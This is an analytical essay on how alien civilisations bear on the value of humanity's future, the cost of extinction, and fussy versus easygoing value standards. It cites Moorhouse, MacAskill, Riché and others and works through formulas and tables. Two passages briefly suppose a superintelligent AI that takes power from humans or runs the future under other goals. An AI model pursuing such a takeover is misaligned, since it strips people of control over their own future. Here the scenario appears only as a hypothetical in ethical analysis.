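Anyone who gives alien flourishing some value still has to decide how much a galaxy would be worth if aliens ran it for their own purposes. The Stackers would get some happiness out of covering an empty galaxy with cubes. That happiness might be worth half as much as the best use of the galaxy, or a billionth as much. It depends on what the Stackers are like and on how quickly value falls, by the evaluator's standard, as a future departs from the best one.

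### A scale made for human futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. They call a future above 0.5 "mostly great" and one above 0.9 "near-best", or a eutopia. The top of the scale is a percentile, so it depends on whose probabilities are used. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes their essay, uses the probabilities of an imaginary observer who is much better informed than we are but can't predict chaotic processes. If the scale used the reader's own probabilities, its top would move whenever the reader learned something.

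They also test how fussy a standard is by considering all the futures in which humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. A standard is fussy if very few of these futures, say fewer than 1%, are mostly great by that standard. It is more easygoing the larger the share of mostly great futures.

Moorhouse and MacAskill wrote about humanity's futures, so their terms need some adjustment for aliens. The range of futures has to cover what different alien species would do with a galaxy, which we know very little about. The top of the scale should be the best use of that galaxy by the evaluator's standard, whoever controls it. A civilisation's value per unit of resources is then the fraction of this best value that it gets from a fixed amount of matter and energy. Zero should be a galaxy that stays empty. Moorhouse and MacAskill set zero at extinction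 with no morally valuable successor, but a cosmopolitan might regard aliens who settled the galaxies after us as such a successor.

Their condition about effort is the hardest to apply to aliens. They imagine humans who drift into the future without aiming at the best outcome, whereas aliens who control a galaxy might be trying very hard to achieve something else. On an easygoing standard this needn't matter much, because a civilisation can meet the standard by accident. On a fussy one, it would probably have to do so deliberately, and aliens would try only if their goals happened to resemble the evaluator's.

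A future with a low score can still contain things of value. One comment in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns of a "missing mood" in talk of fractions, since our world might score only a tiny fraction even without any harm or pain.

### Adding and multiplying

Moorhouse and MacAskill think a single flaw can remove most of a future's value, even if nobody living in it complains. For instance, a society might consist of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss who have no friends and learn nothing. Someone who believes wellbeing is just pleasant experience would consider this society excellent, but someone who believes friendship and knowledge are also part of wellbeing would think it wasted most of its potential. They would disagree just as much about an alien species that lived this way.

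To show how one flaw can do so much damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat value as a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. With five factors,

V = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄ × f₅,

where each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The average score on a single factor is 0.5, but the average value of V is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The 75th percentile is 0.034, so three quarters of futures score no higher than that. Moorhouse and MacAskill give 0.48 as the best feasible score in this model. That is the 99.9th percentile, and at the 99.99th, which their definition calls for, V is about 0.64. Fewer than 1% of futures reach even half of 0.64, so anyone whose standard fitted this model would count as fussy by their test.

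Suppose an alien species, the Choristers, are happy, free, learned and devoted to one another, but are all practically the same person. They score 1 on each of four factors and 0.1 on diversity. Their average score is 0.82, but the product of their scores is only 0.1. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a shorter presentation of the argument, concludes that a eutopia has to do very well on essentially every factor. With five equal factors, each would have to be about 0.87 to make a future mostly great, and about 0.98 to make it near-best.

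Whether an anti-realist should multiply or add the factors depends on what she cares about. The Clockmakers feel nothing, so they score 0 on happiness, and if we multiply, their galaxy is worthless however good their symphonies are. That is the right result if she values music only because somebody enjoys it. If she thinks symphonies nobody enjoys still have value, she should add at least some of the factors instead.

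The expected value of the future also depends on how she draws up the list. If she splits friendship into "friendship" and "love", and the two vary independently, the expected value halves, although her values haven't changed. It also depends on whether the factors are independent. If all five always had the same score f, V would be f⁵ and its average would be 1/6, more than five times as high as with independent factors. Real factors are probably somewhere in between, because a species that can feel is more likely to have friendships as well as happiness, and a species that can't feel may have neither. We should therefore expect both more alien galaxies worth nothing and more very good ones than the simple model implies.

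Finally, the model multiplies factors between 0 and 1, so the result can't be negative. It therefore can't represent a galaxy that is worse than an empty one, as the Masters' galaxy might be.

### When twice the galaxies are twice as good

So far, size hasn't come into it. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, make twice the value. Each galaxy contributes to the total independently of the others, so if aliens run n galaxies and their value per unit of resources is a, the total is

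V = a × n,

measured in galaxies put to their best use. Twenty billion galaxies at 0.01 are worth as much as 200 million used perfectly. An ideal society that never left the Milky Way would achieve only a 20-billionth of what humanity could have achieved, assuming nobody else used the other galaxies for anything very good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that on a linear view, a civilisation must settle nearly every galaxy it can reach and also use the matter there in the right way to come close to the best possible future. Because galaxies count independently, some arrangement of matter must produce more value per unit of resources than any other, and the best possible future consists of as many copies of it as will fit. The arrangement might be a planet with a very long history, or a brief, simple experience of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They suspect that, of the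 astronomical number of ways a civilisation could use its matter, the vast majority would be worth essentially nothing and very few would come close to the best.

They expect value per unit of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases are enormously larger than the rest, as with personal wealth or the size of cities. Their evidence comes mostly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. They suspect he was exaggerating, but point out that he had an ordinary human brain and that other kinds of mind might be capable of far more. They also cite a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) in which over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

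This is suggestive, but respondents who compare the intensity of two memories aren't measuring how much value a kilogram of matter can produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that mere uncertainty about the distribution is enough to make the expected distribution fat-tailed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best use of a galaxy is twice as good as a typical use, and a 10% chance that it is a thousand times as good. On average it is

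0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101.8

times as good. The unlikely possibility accounts for nearly all of that number. The calculation takes the value of a typical use as its fixed unit, which makes sense if we are unsure what minds are capable of feeling. A person who is unsure about her own values has no such fixed unit, and if she held the value of the best use constant instead, a typical use would average 0.45.

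Many people would also dislike the ideal this reasoning leads to. A universe tiled with identical sugar cubes of bliss looks much like something the Stackers would build. Someone who thinks the billionth copy adds less than the first doesn't value each galaxy independently, so her view isn't linear, at least about copies. Moorhouse and MacAskill could reply that she just has a more specific idea of the best arrangement, one that is as large as a galaxy and full of variety. That reply works if she wants variety only within each galaxy, but not if she wants galaxies to differ from one another.

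Forethought mentions the complication that a civilisation with linear values might do best through acausal trade, which means bargaining with distant civilisations it can never contact. Each would do something the other values because it expects the other to reason in the same way. The civilisation would trade with the most valuable partners first, so extra resources would bring it less and less. Even then, a good future would have to revolve around a very unusual project, so the target would still be narrow.

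None of this automatically favours humans over aliens. If our descendants simply do whatever they enjoy, they might achieve 0.02 of a galaxy's potential value, where the Stackers would have achieved 0.01. Both lose nearly all of the value, and the difference in goals accounts for only 0.01. If our descendants instead work out their idealised values, which match the evaluator's, and pursue them fully, they might achieve 0.9, while the Stackers, after thinking just as carefully about cubes, still achieve 0.01. So on a fussy standard, the value lost when aliens run a galaxy depends heavily on how well humans would have run it.

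### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Linear views have consequences that many people find hard to accept. One is that a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, is something like 10¹⁷ times better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, because the utopia occupies roughly one of the 10²² stars that humans could reach. Someone who accepts this ranking could still refuse the gamble, by following a rule against staking everything on tiny chances, but the ranking itself seems wrong. One remedy is a bounded view, on which value has an upper limit.

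The limit could apply to the value of the whole universe. For example, let x be the total amount of good in the universe, and let the value of the universe be

V(x) = x / (x + 1).

V can approach 1 but never reach it, and the first unit of good takes it halfway there. Suppose humanity could add at most 100 units. The table shows what share of the largest possible gain in V humanity would achieve by adding fewer, first in an otherwise empty universe and then in one where aliens have already produced a million units.

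| Units humanity adds | Otherwise empty universe | Universe with a million alien units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 92% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

In the empty universe this standard is easygoing, since humanity could waste nine-tenths of its potential and lose only 8% of the possible gain. In the crowded one, V is already so close to its limit that humanity's 100 units would raise it by only about a ten-billionth, and ten units would raise it by a tenth as much. The curve is practically straight over the short stretch that humanity can affect, so the view is just as fussy as a linear one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the real universe is very likely crowded in this sense, because on leading cosmological theories the part we can observe is tiny compared with the whole, which could be infinite.

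Their argument relies on a smooth curve looking straight over a small enough interval, but what counts as small depends on the curve. If the value of the universe were 1 − e⁻ˣ instead, adding ten units would always achieve more than 99.99% of what adding 100 would, however much the aliens had already produced. The alien background would shrink both gains by the same proportion, so the standard would stay easygoing. Even in a crowded universe, then, the argument works only if the curve straightens out as the universe fills up, or if its limit is so high that humanity's whole contribution is small by comparison. Someone who sets a limit for an enormous universe will probably choose a high one, so I think the argument usually succeeds.

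The argument also assumes that the aliens' lives have value by the evaluator's standard. A strict parochialist gives them none, so she counts the million alien units as zero. The first column of percentages then applies however many aliens there are, and she can remain easygoing. A person with this kind of ceiling who cares about aliens may therefore have to become more demanding about humanity's future.

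Whether the parochialist can ignore the background depends on what she values. If only human lives count, alien civilisations add nothing. If she holds the values claim, the Cousins count too, and a vast universe might contain many species like them. If one civilisation in a million resembled the Cousins, a trillion civilisations would include a million like them, and her view could become nearly linear. An infinite universe might even contain other humans, whom she would have to count under the species claim too.

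### A ceiling on what humanity adds

A cosmopolitan who wants to stay easygoing could apply the limit only to the difference humanity makes. The limit would have to be low enough for humanity to get near it, or the view would again be almost linear. But Moorhouse and MacAskill object that someone with this kind of view can prefer an obviously worse prospect.

Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to contain no happiness or ten units of it. Under plan A, humanity adds ten units in either case. Under plan B, humanity adds 21 units if the rest of the universe has none, and one unit if it has ten. The total is equally likely to be 10 or 20 under plan A, and 11 or 21 under plan B, so plan B is clearly better for anyone who cares about the total. But if the value of humanity's contribution is capped at ten units, plan A is worth ten for certain, while plan B is worth either ten or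 one, for an average of 5.5.

This is a serious problem for a cosmopolitan, because she cares about the aliens' ten units yet ignores them when she chooses. A parochialist who thinks that nobody else's future has value avoids it. The rest of the universe is always worth zero to her, so the total value equals the difference humanity makes. She would choose plan A, which by her values also leads to the better universe.

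Any bounded view must also say how good and bad things combine. We could add up the goods and the bads separately, apply the limit to each sum, and then put the results together. Or we could subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the limit once. For g units of good and b units of bad,

separately: V = v(g) + v(−b)

jointly: V = v(g − b).

The function v(x) = x / (1 + |x|) works like the earlier formula but also has a lower limit of −1. Suppose the Masters' galaxy contains 1,000 units of happiness and 100 units of slaves' misery. If we combine them jointly, the galaxy scores v(1,000 − 100) = v(900), or about 0.999. If we combine them separately, it scores v(1,000) + v(−100), which is 0.999 − 0.990, or about 0.009. The same amounts of happiness and misery therefore make the galaxy nearly perfect under the joint method and nearly worthless under the separate one.

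Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to add up goods and bads separately, but doing so makes a standard extremely fussy about bads. They imagine a civilisation that fills 10²² stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bads, or about one star system's worth. If one star system of good lives is enough to get at least halfway to the upper limit on value, one star system of bad lives is enough to get at least halfway to the lower limit, which would stop the future from being mostly great. Very few species that spread across galaxies, including ours, seem likely to keep their bads below that level.

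Combining them jointly is more forgiving, and Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that it probably gives an easygoing standard if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough. But they object to it on other grounds. Suppose happiness and misery balance exactly across millions of galaxies, so that the total is 0. Adding one happy solar system could then make the whole future mostly great, which seems far too large an effect. And if bad futures have no lower limit, or a very low one, even a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, which makes human extinction look attractive. Forethought notes that aliens could reverse this last conclusion. Someone who expected aliens to settle our part of the universe in our absence, and thought them more likely than us to make it terrible, might still want humanity to survive.

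Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that an easygoing standard is unlikely to be correct. For an anti-realist, "correct" can only mean something like "what I would still accept after reflection", and she might accept or reject an easygoing standard after reflection. She may find the example of the one happy solar system silly but still feel sure that the common-sense utopia is nearly as good as things need to get. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that this feeling is partly an illusion, like a worker's belief that one more pay rise would make him content. Perhaps it is, but her satisfaction with the utopia is also some evidence about what she values. If she can't decide, she needs a way to weigh the two kinds of standard against each other.

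### Is value fragile?

The best-known statement of the fussy position is Yudkowsky's claim that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals would be almost worthless. He argues that human values have several parts, and that losing just one could ruin everything. One part is boredom, which keeps people seeking novelty, and another is consciousness, without which a successful civilisation would have nobody to enjoy its success. His argument has the same structure as the five-factor model, except that he expects some factors to fall almost to zero.

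The researcher Katja Grace doubts that any gap between a description of a good future and what is truly good would destroy all the value. She also points out that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of small difference. Removing boredom completely is a small change only in the sense that boredom is one item on a list. We would hardly expect someone who became bored 5% more slowly to ruin a galaxy. Grace's doubts are partly about AI systems that people could keep correcting, and we could not do that with aliens who already run a distant galaxy. But her point about the examples applies to aliens too.

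The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has said how to measure how far apart two sets of values are. In the discussion that followed, John Wentworth offered a rough way to think about it. Start from the best possible state of the world and move away from it in various directions. With two directions and the best state set at 1, value near the top is approximately

V ≈ 1 − ½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂²),

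where d₁ and d₂ are the distances moved, and λ₁ and λ₂ show how much we care about each. Let the first direction be the style of the aliens' buildings, with λ₁ = 0.01, and the second be how much they feel, with λ₂ = 2. A species that differs from our ideal by one unit in its buildings scores 0.995. One that differs by one unit in how much it feels scores 0. Both are equally far from us, so "slightly different values" tells us very little until we know which values differ.

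Wentworth says that his model has many problems, one of which is that the formula holds only near the best state. A species with a separate evolutionary history could be far from that state in many directions at once. Grace's criticism therefore does more to undermine the claim that small differences are fatal than to show that alien galaxies would be good.

A separate argument for Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't depend on measuring distance. Almost everything we value takes resources, and a civilisation with no interest in our kind of good will usually serve its own goals better by using those resources for something else. The Gardeners look after their moss-keepers because happy keepers grow better moss. If the Gardeners' rulers invent a machine that grows moss even better, they will have no further reason to look after the keepers.

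This argument is strongest against a species that pursues one goal to the extreme. Human societies don't do this, and other evolved species might not either. A species that wanted a comfortable life, some peace and a large family might leave alone much that it had no particular reason to remove. It might also share some of our goals, because any species that evolved had to survive and reproduce. If so, the resources it used for itself would also produce some things we value. "Almost nothing" therefore seems too confident a prediction for evolved aliens, though it may be right for those that would convert whole galaxies into one kind of object.

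### Soares's guess

To estimate the loss roughly, Soares imagines choosing an evolved alien species at random and letting its coherent extrapolated volition decide what happens to every galaxy that humans could have reached. His best guess is that this would be "a whole lot better than an empty universe" but far worse than letting humanity's decide. He suspects, without much confidence, that the aliens would lose orders of magnitude of value even compared with humans who never had help from superintelligent machines. Taken literally, that means a factor of at least a hundred. He expects a large drop even excluding aliens who want only squiggles and aliens who are cruel.

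He expects most alien-run regions to be either "pretty good" or "meh". By "pretty good" he means at least as good as filling the region with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. By "meh" he means worse than that, but no worse than emptiness. He thinks outcomes worse than emptiness are fairly rare, and that there is almost no chance of the very worst ones.

An alien species that shares some of our values could be better or worse than one that shares none. A species indifferent to consciousness will probably produce little joy or agony, whereas one that cares about conscious experience could create vast amounts of either. Soares guesses that sharing some values helps on balance, but he admits that a species can be both sentient and sadistic, with humans as his example.

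Soares warns that his probabilities are "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff". They don't come from a quantitative model, and he says he might revise many of them if he thought for a few more minutes. His general reason for expecting a large loss is that a good future by cosmopolitan standards has to meet many separate requirements, and a random species is unlikely to care about exactly the right combination. This is a good reason to think that aliens would miss the best outcome, but it doesn't show that they would miss it by a factor of a hundred. That depends on how much value is lost when each requirement goes unmet.

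Whether Soares is right to guess that alien galaxies are better than empty ones depends mainly on how common cruel species are. His guess that they are far worse than human ones depends on the evaluator's standard as well as on what aliens are like. An easygoing cosmopolitan could accept everything Soares believes about aliens and still value a typical alien galaxy at 0.8.

Further reflection might lower an alien galaxy's score even if it leads us to value that galaxy more. In *Cosmopolitan value*, a wiki entry last edited in 2017, Yudkowsky allows that we might come to value an alien civilisation that at first seemed bizarre, once we understood more. But reflection could also reveal better uses for a galaxy than any we have thought of. Suppose that a galaxy of ordinary happy humans counts as 1, and that someone now gives the Stackers' galaxy 1 as well and the best use she can imagine 10.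 After a century of thought, she gives the Stackers' galaxy 3, but she has also discovered a use worth 1,000. The Stackers' score has fallen from 0.1 (1/10) to 0.003 (3/1,000), although she values their galaxy three times as much as before.

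## What is a universe full of aliens worth on each view?

Someone who has put a value on a typical alien galaxy can then ask what a universe full of such galaxies would be worth, and how much would be lost if humanity weren't there too. Her answers depend on both her stance and her standard, as a small invented example illustrates.

As an illustration, suppose the universe has 100 equal regions. If humanity survives, it will hold 30 of them and aliens will hold the other 70. If humanity dies out, aliens will also settle 20 of the 30 regions humanity would have held, and the last 10 will stay empty.

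Let h be the value of a region that humans run, and a the value of a region that aliens run. As before, the best use of a region counts as 1 and an empty region as 0. If humanity survives, the total value is

30h + 70a.

If humanity dies out, aliens hold 90 regions, which are worth 90a. Extinction therefore costs

(30h + 70a) − 90a = 30h − 20a.

Humans could also survive and make better use of their regions. If they raised each one from h to 1, which we can call perfecting the human future, the gain would be

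30(1 − h).

These formulas assume the linear view, on which each region counts independently of the others, and that humans and aliens neither fight nor trade.

Suppose someone with an easygoing standard values a human region at 0.9, and someone with a fussy standard values it at 0.05. Parochialists with either standard value an alien region at 0. An easygoing cosmopolitan values it at 0.8, and a fussy one values it at 0.01.

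| View | h | a | Total value | Cost of extinction | Gain from perfecting the human future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopolitan, easygoing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 83 | 11 | 3 |
| Cosmopolitan, fussy | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 28.5 |
| Parochial, easygoing | 0.9 | 0 | 27 | 27 | 3 |
| Parochial, fussy | 0.05 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 28.5 |

Each row has its own scale, so the useful comparisons are within a row. The easygoing cosmopolitan's number is 38 times the fussy one's, but that doesn't mean the easygoing one values the universe 38 times as much.

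### Surviving or doing better

A parochialist loses everything when humanity dies out, because she gives the aliens' regions no value. The easygoing cosmopolitan loses 11 out of 83, or about 13%. The fussy cosmopolitan loses 1.3 out of 2.2, or 59%, because she thinks aliens get only a fifth as much value out of a region as humans do.

Fussiness has a larger effect on priorities. For both easygoing people, preventing extinction is worth several times as much as perfecting the future. For both fussy people, perfecting the future is worth around 20 times as much as preventing extinction, because most human futures, like the alien ones, are worth little by a fussy standard. If h is 0.05, humans who survive and settle all their regions still miss 95% of what those regions could have been worth.

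Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses whether improving civilisation's long-term path might be more valuable than reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or drastically loses its potential. In the example, the answer depends on h. For a parochialist, the loss from extinction is 30h and the gain from perfection is 30(1 − h), which are equal when h is 0.5. For someone who values alien regions exactly as much as human ones, the loss from extinction is only 10h, and the two are equal when h is 0.75. A person who values a human region at 0.6 should therefore care more about survival if she is parochial, and more about improvement if she values alien regions equally.

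The two goals also affect each other, since the human future can't go well unless there is one. Suppose the fussy cosmopolitan gives humanity a 10% chance of making its regions perfect and a 90% chance of leaving them at 0.05. Her h should then be the average,

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145,

and extinction costs 30 × 0.145 − 0.2 = 4.15, over three times as much as before. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is now worth about 0.04 to her. If humanity survives, raising its chance of perfection by one percentage point is worth 0.285, which is still seven times as much. She should work on survival only if it is at least seven times as easy to influence.

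Humanity could also lose its regions without dying out. Forethought imagines a superintelligent AI that takes power from humans and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves our species as we have conserved giant pandas. If this AI settled humanity's 30 regions and kept the aliens out, the loss would be the full 30h. According to one commenter in the forum thread *Alien colonization of Earth's impact*, preventing the takeover is about three times as good as preventing extinction for someone who is indifferent between human and alien settlement and thinks the AI's future is no better than empty space. The invented example gives the same ratio, since the takeover loses 30h and extinction loses 10h. A parochialist would think the two disasters equally bad.

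### Do valuable aliens make human extinction matter less?

In 2022, Maxwell Tabarrok addressed people who share Peter Singer's concern for non-human creatures and Derek Parfit's concern for the distant future. Parfit had compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys humanity's whole future. Tabarrok argued that if aliens will produce the value of that future anyway, the second war is not so much worse than the first.

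His claim is easier to assess with a general version of the formula. Let H be the number of regions humanity would hold, and q the share of them that others would reclaim if it died out. Extinction then costs

H(h − qa).

In the invented example, H is 30 and q is two thirds. Tabarrok's argument works only if q is close to 1 and a is close to h. He defends the second assumption by saying that even if we discovered an alien civilisation, we would have too little evidence to think humans were much better or worse than average at producing value.

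If both assumptions are true, extinction is much less bad than Parfit supposed, but on a linear view his ranking could easily still hold. Suppose aliens would use space exactly as well as humans and would reclaim 99.9% of it. Extinction would then mean losing the equivalent of 0.03 regions. Even if each region were only a single galaxy with 100 billion stars, that would be three billion stars, compared with the one planet that Parfit's first war devastates. The two wars would be nearly as bad as each other only if aliens replaced us almost perfectly.

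Tabarrok also concludes that people who value aliens should be more willing to take risks with humanity's future. Consider a gamble that perfects the human future with probability p and otherwise ends in extinction. If C is the cost of extinction and G is the gain from perfection, the gamble has a higher expected value than carrying on as before when

p > C / (C + G).

The easygoing parochialist needs a 90% chance of success, and the easygoing cosmopolitan needs 79%. The fussy parochialist needs only 5%, and the fussy cosmopolitan 4.4%. So Tabarrok is right that valuing aliens makes such gambles look better, but a fussy standard makes far more difference. The calculation also leaves out the people alive today, who would die if the gamble failed and might reasonably object to it.

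A reply posted the same week pointed out that Tabarrok had assumed aliens would turn resources into value as efficiently as we would. If they were half as efficient, the loss from extinction in the invented example would double to 20h. The reply's author accepted the assumption for lack of better evidence, but thought that evolutionary biology and economic history might one day show whether our society is unusual among civilisations. The author admitted that nobody can yet reliably model how civilisations form.

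### How much would others reclaim?

Lukas Finnveden used the same general formula in 2019. He simulated how civilisations might spread and estimated that if humanity went extinct, aliens would eventually settle 64% of the space it would otherwise have claimed. If aliens are as valuable as we are, preventing human extinction is worth 36% of what it would be worth if they had no value. If they are half as valuable, the figure is 68%. Under other reasonable assumptions, Finnveden found that aliens would still settle between about 50% and 80% of that space, though he had less confidence in his estimates of how common civilisations are.

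Replacements could also come from Earth. In a 2023 remark, MacAskill wrote that someone could reasonably put a 90% chance on another technologically capable species evolving here after us, and a 90% chance on aliens settling the solar systems we would have settled. If the two chances are independent, and the new species would spread as we would have, there is a 99% chance that something replaces us. MacAskill added that such a person could also expect the aliens to be about as valuable as we are, in which case human extinction would destroy almost nothing of value beyond the lives it ended. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect. If we are alone there and no other such species evolves on Earth, q is 0, and the value of aliens makes no difference to how bad extinction would be.

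Maxime Riché collects many of these remarks in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) and divides the issue into hypotheses. The "civ-saturation" hypothesis is that civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity spreads into space, so q is high. The "civ-similarity" hypothesis is that a human civilisation would produce about as much value per unit of resources as others would, so a is close to h. If both are true, whether humanity becomes a spacefaring civilisation matters little compared with how good that civilisation would be. He calls this combination the "existence neutrality" hypothesis.

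Riché's best guess in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* is that q is 84%, and he uses Finnveden's 64% as a conservative alternative. The 84% is an average over possible universes, weighted towards those where our choices have larger effects, so it isn't the probability that aliens would replace us. It also depends on which effects a person counts.

According to causal decision theory, people should consider only what their actions would cause, while under evidential decision theory they can also consider what their actions are evidence for. A very large universe might contain exact copies of us, who will choose whatever we choose, so under evidential decision theory we can count the effects of their choices as well as ours.

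Suppose we think two universes are equally likely: a lonely one, where nobody would reclaim our regions, and a crowded one, where aliens would reclaim all of them. The crowded universe contains ten times as many copies of us, but each copy's descendants get only half as much space. Someone who counts only her own effects gives the lonely universe a weight of 1 and the crowded one 0.5, so her average reclaimed share is 0.5/1.5, or 33%. Someone who counts all the copies gives them weights of 1 and 5, so her average is 5/6, or 83%. The two people would act on different values of q even though they agree about what the universe might be like. Riché accepts that civ-saturation is mostly incorrect for people who count only what they cause themselves.

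He thinks 84% could be too low even for those who count their copies, because it ignores the chance that another species on Earth would take our place. Earth should stay habitable for another one or two billion years. The figure could also be too high if resources decay before a later civilisation arrives.

### Would others do as well as humans?

Riché gives two main reasons to expect a and h to be similar. First, we know very little about how a civilisation's ancestry affects what it does with galaxies, so we should start by assuming that ours is typical. Second, only certain kinds of species ever reach the stars. Doing so may require social animals with large brains, societies that reward invention, and individuals who are good at gaining influence. If so, the species that succeed on different planets might resemble one another more than two randomly chosen species would.

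Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz take the opposite view in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They think our idealised values probably depend on human culture or the structure of the human brain, and so overlap more with our descendants' values than with aliens'. Future civilisations will have powerful tools for getting what they want, so we should prefer that ours settles space.

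For an anti-realist, Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument seems stronger than the appeal to ignorance. Suppose a woman has to choose between dinners cooked by two strangers, and knows only that one of them grew up in her village. She has some reason to prefer that cook's dinner, because the same village kitchens shaped the cook's food and her own tastes. Similarly, the history that shaped the anti-realist's standard also shaped humanity, which gives the anti-realist a reason to expect h to be higher than a. This doesn't show how much higher, and if the standard is demanding enough, both may be low.

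Riché lists this consideration among the existing arguments. He also accepts that civ-similarity would fail if only our precise values counted and we succeeded in building a civilisation that pursued them. But he speculatively guesses that other civilisations would produce 95–99% as much value per unit of resources as ours. He uses a more cautious 90% when he works out the practical consequences.

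The table compares these writers' assumptions. The last column is 1 − q(a/h), the share of the human future's value that extinction would destroy after others reclaimed what they could.

| Writer | Share reclaimed (q) | Alien value relative to human value (a/h) | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabarrok | Nearly all | About 1 | Very little |
| Finnveden | 64% | 1, or alternatively 0.5 | 36%, or 68% |
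| MacAskill's example | 99% | About 1 | About 1% |
| Riché | 84% | 0.9 | 24% |
| Brauner and Grosse-Holz | Uncertain | Below 1 | Not estimated |

The last column needs only the ratio of a to h. To decide whether survival or improvement matters more, we also need h itself. Suppose the easygoing cosmopolitan accepts Riché's numbers and still values a human region at 0.9. With 30 human regions, extinction costs her

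30 × 0.9 × 0.244 = 6.6,

while perfecting the human future gains only 3. She has accepted most of the existence neutrality hypothesis, yet survival is still worth more to her than perfection. If her h were 0.05, extinction would cost about 0.4 and perfection would gain 28.5.

Riché's conclusion that improvement matters more depends on his assumption that there is much to improve. In his model, a human civilisation is worth 1 if it effectively pursues ideal values, such as humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, and 0 if it is run by an AI with other goals. His optimistic scenario gives humanity an even chance of success. If humanity fails, there is an even chance that no civilisation from Earth settles space. Humanity therefore succeeds in two thirds of the cases where a civilisation from Earth does settle space, so h is 2/3. Extinction then lowers value by 4.9, and perfection raises it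 by 10.

One critic found civ-similarity implausible because people can influence what humans do in the future but not what aliens do. Riché answered that the hypothesis compares the average value the two kinds of civilisation will produce, not how far we can change them. His answer is fair, and the critic's point supports his practical advice. If we can improve only the human regions, and others would use those regions about as well as we would on our present course, we have more reason to improve how we use them.

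### Alien futures worse than nothing

So far a has been at least 0, but it could be negative. A galaxy run by the Masters, who keep slaves and enjoy their pain, might be worse than an empty one. If a is negative, replacement makes human extinction worse, because aliens would turn 20 human regions into regions worse than empty ones. With h at 0.9 and a at −0.5, the total value of the universe is 27 − 35 = −8, and extinction lowers it by 27 + 10 = 37. The universe is then worse than an empty one, but humanity's survival is worth more than it was to any of the four people in the first table. In Finnveden's model, if aliens do as much harm per region as humans do good, preventing extinction is worth 1.64 times as much as it would be if alien regions had no value.

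A few cruel species can make the average negative, especially on a fussy standard. Suppose that one alien region in ten scores −0.5 because of cruelty, while the others keep the scores from the first table. For the easygoing cosmopolitan, a is still 0.67. For the fussy one,

a = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.041,

and her total for the whole universe falls to about −1.4. The harmless aliens produce so little value by her standard that a small number of cruel ones outweigh them. A strict parochialist gives alien misery no weight, so her numbers don't change. But someone might think that alien happiness adds nothing while alien misery still makes the universe worse. For her, a could be negative but never positive, and extinction would always cost at least 30h.

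Brian Tomasik, who writes about space settlement and suffering on his website Reducing Suffering, thinks h may be negative too. He expects human expansion to increase suffering on balance, because it would turn lifeless matter into minds, some of which would suffer terribly. He considers expansion most clearly bad if nobody else would settle the space. Humans would add less suffering, and might even reduce the total, if aliens would settle it anyway.

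Suppose h is −0.2. If no aliens would replace us, humanity's survival changes the value of its 30 regions by −6. If aliens would reclaim 20 of them and are equally bad, the change is −6 + 4 = −2. If a is −0.4 instead, the change is −6 + 8 = 2, so human survival makes the universe better by keeping out something worse. Here, that is true whenever aliens are more than one and a half times as bad as humans. These sums cover only the distant regions and leave out the deaths of everyone alive when humanity went extinct, which most people would regard as a catastrophe whatever happened in those regions.

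Tomasik gives reasons for and against thinking that aliens would be worse than humans. Human settlement might be more humane than that of a random species, since humans value compassion a lot and another species probably values something else more. He suggests the result might have been kinder if bonobos had taken our place, but much less kind if chimpanzees or killer whales had. On the other hand, a human civilisation might contain more minds that we recognise as sentient, and so more suffering that we would count. Humans and aliens could also fight over space, which might be worse than either settling it alone.

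Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that a species has to cooperate well to travel to other stars, so those that do might be more peaceful than we are. Tomasik replied that a dictatorship could also keep the peace, as could a fierce loyalty to one's own group that left outsiders unprotected. He also thinks the chance that others would settle our region in our place is no higher than about 70%.

Even someone this pessimistic has much to gain from a better human future. If h is −0.2, just making the human regions no worse than empty gains 6, which is more than extinction gains in either of the cases with aliens. Making them perfect gains 36. A person who cares only about preventing suffering would count only the gain of 6, because on her standard no region can score above 0.

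Humans might also be able to improve aliens' regions. Finnveden imagines a neighbouring civilisation that experiments on minds without caring about their pain. Humans might pay it to use the future equivalent of anaesthetic. In the invented example, aliens hold 70 regions and humans hold 30, so raising each alien region from 0.8 to 0.85 would gain 3.5. The easygoing cosmopolitan would value that more than perfecting every human region.

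### Can we act on a number we don't know?

All these calculations require a value for a, and nobody has observed an alien civilisation. An astrobiologist who commented on Riché's work accepted that all sentient beings matter in principle, but thought we know too little about life, sentience and space travel to let aliens affect our priorities. The astrobiologist would treat humans as the only conscious civilisation until somebody proves otherwise.

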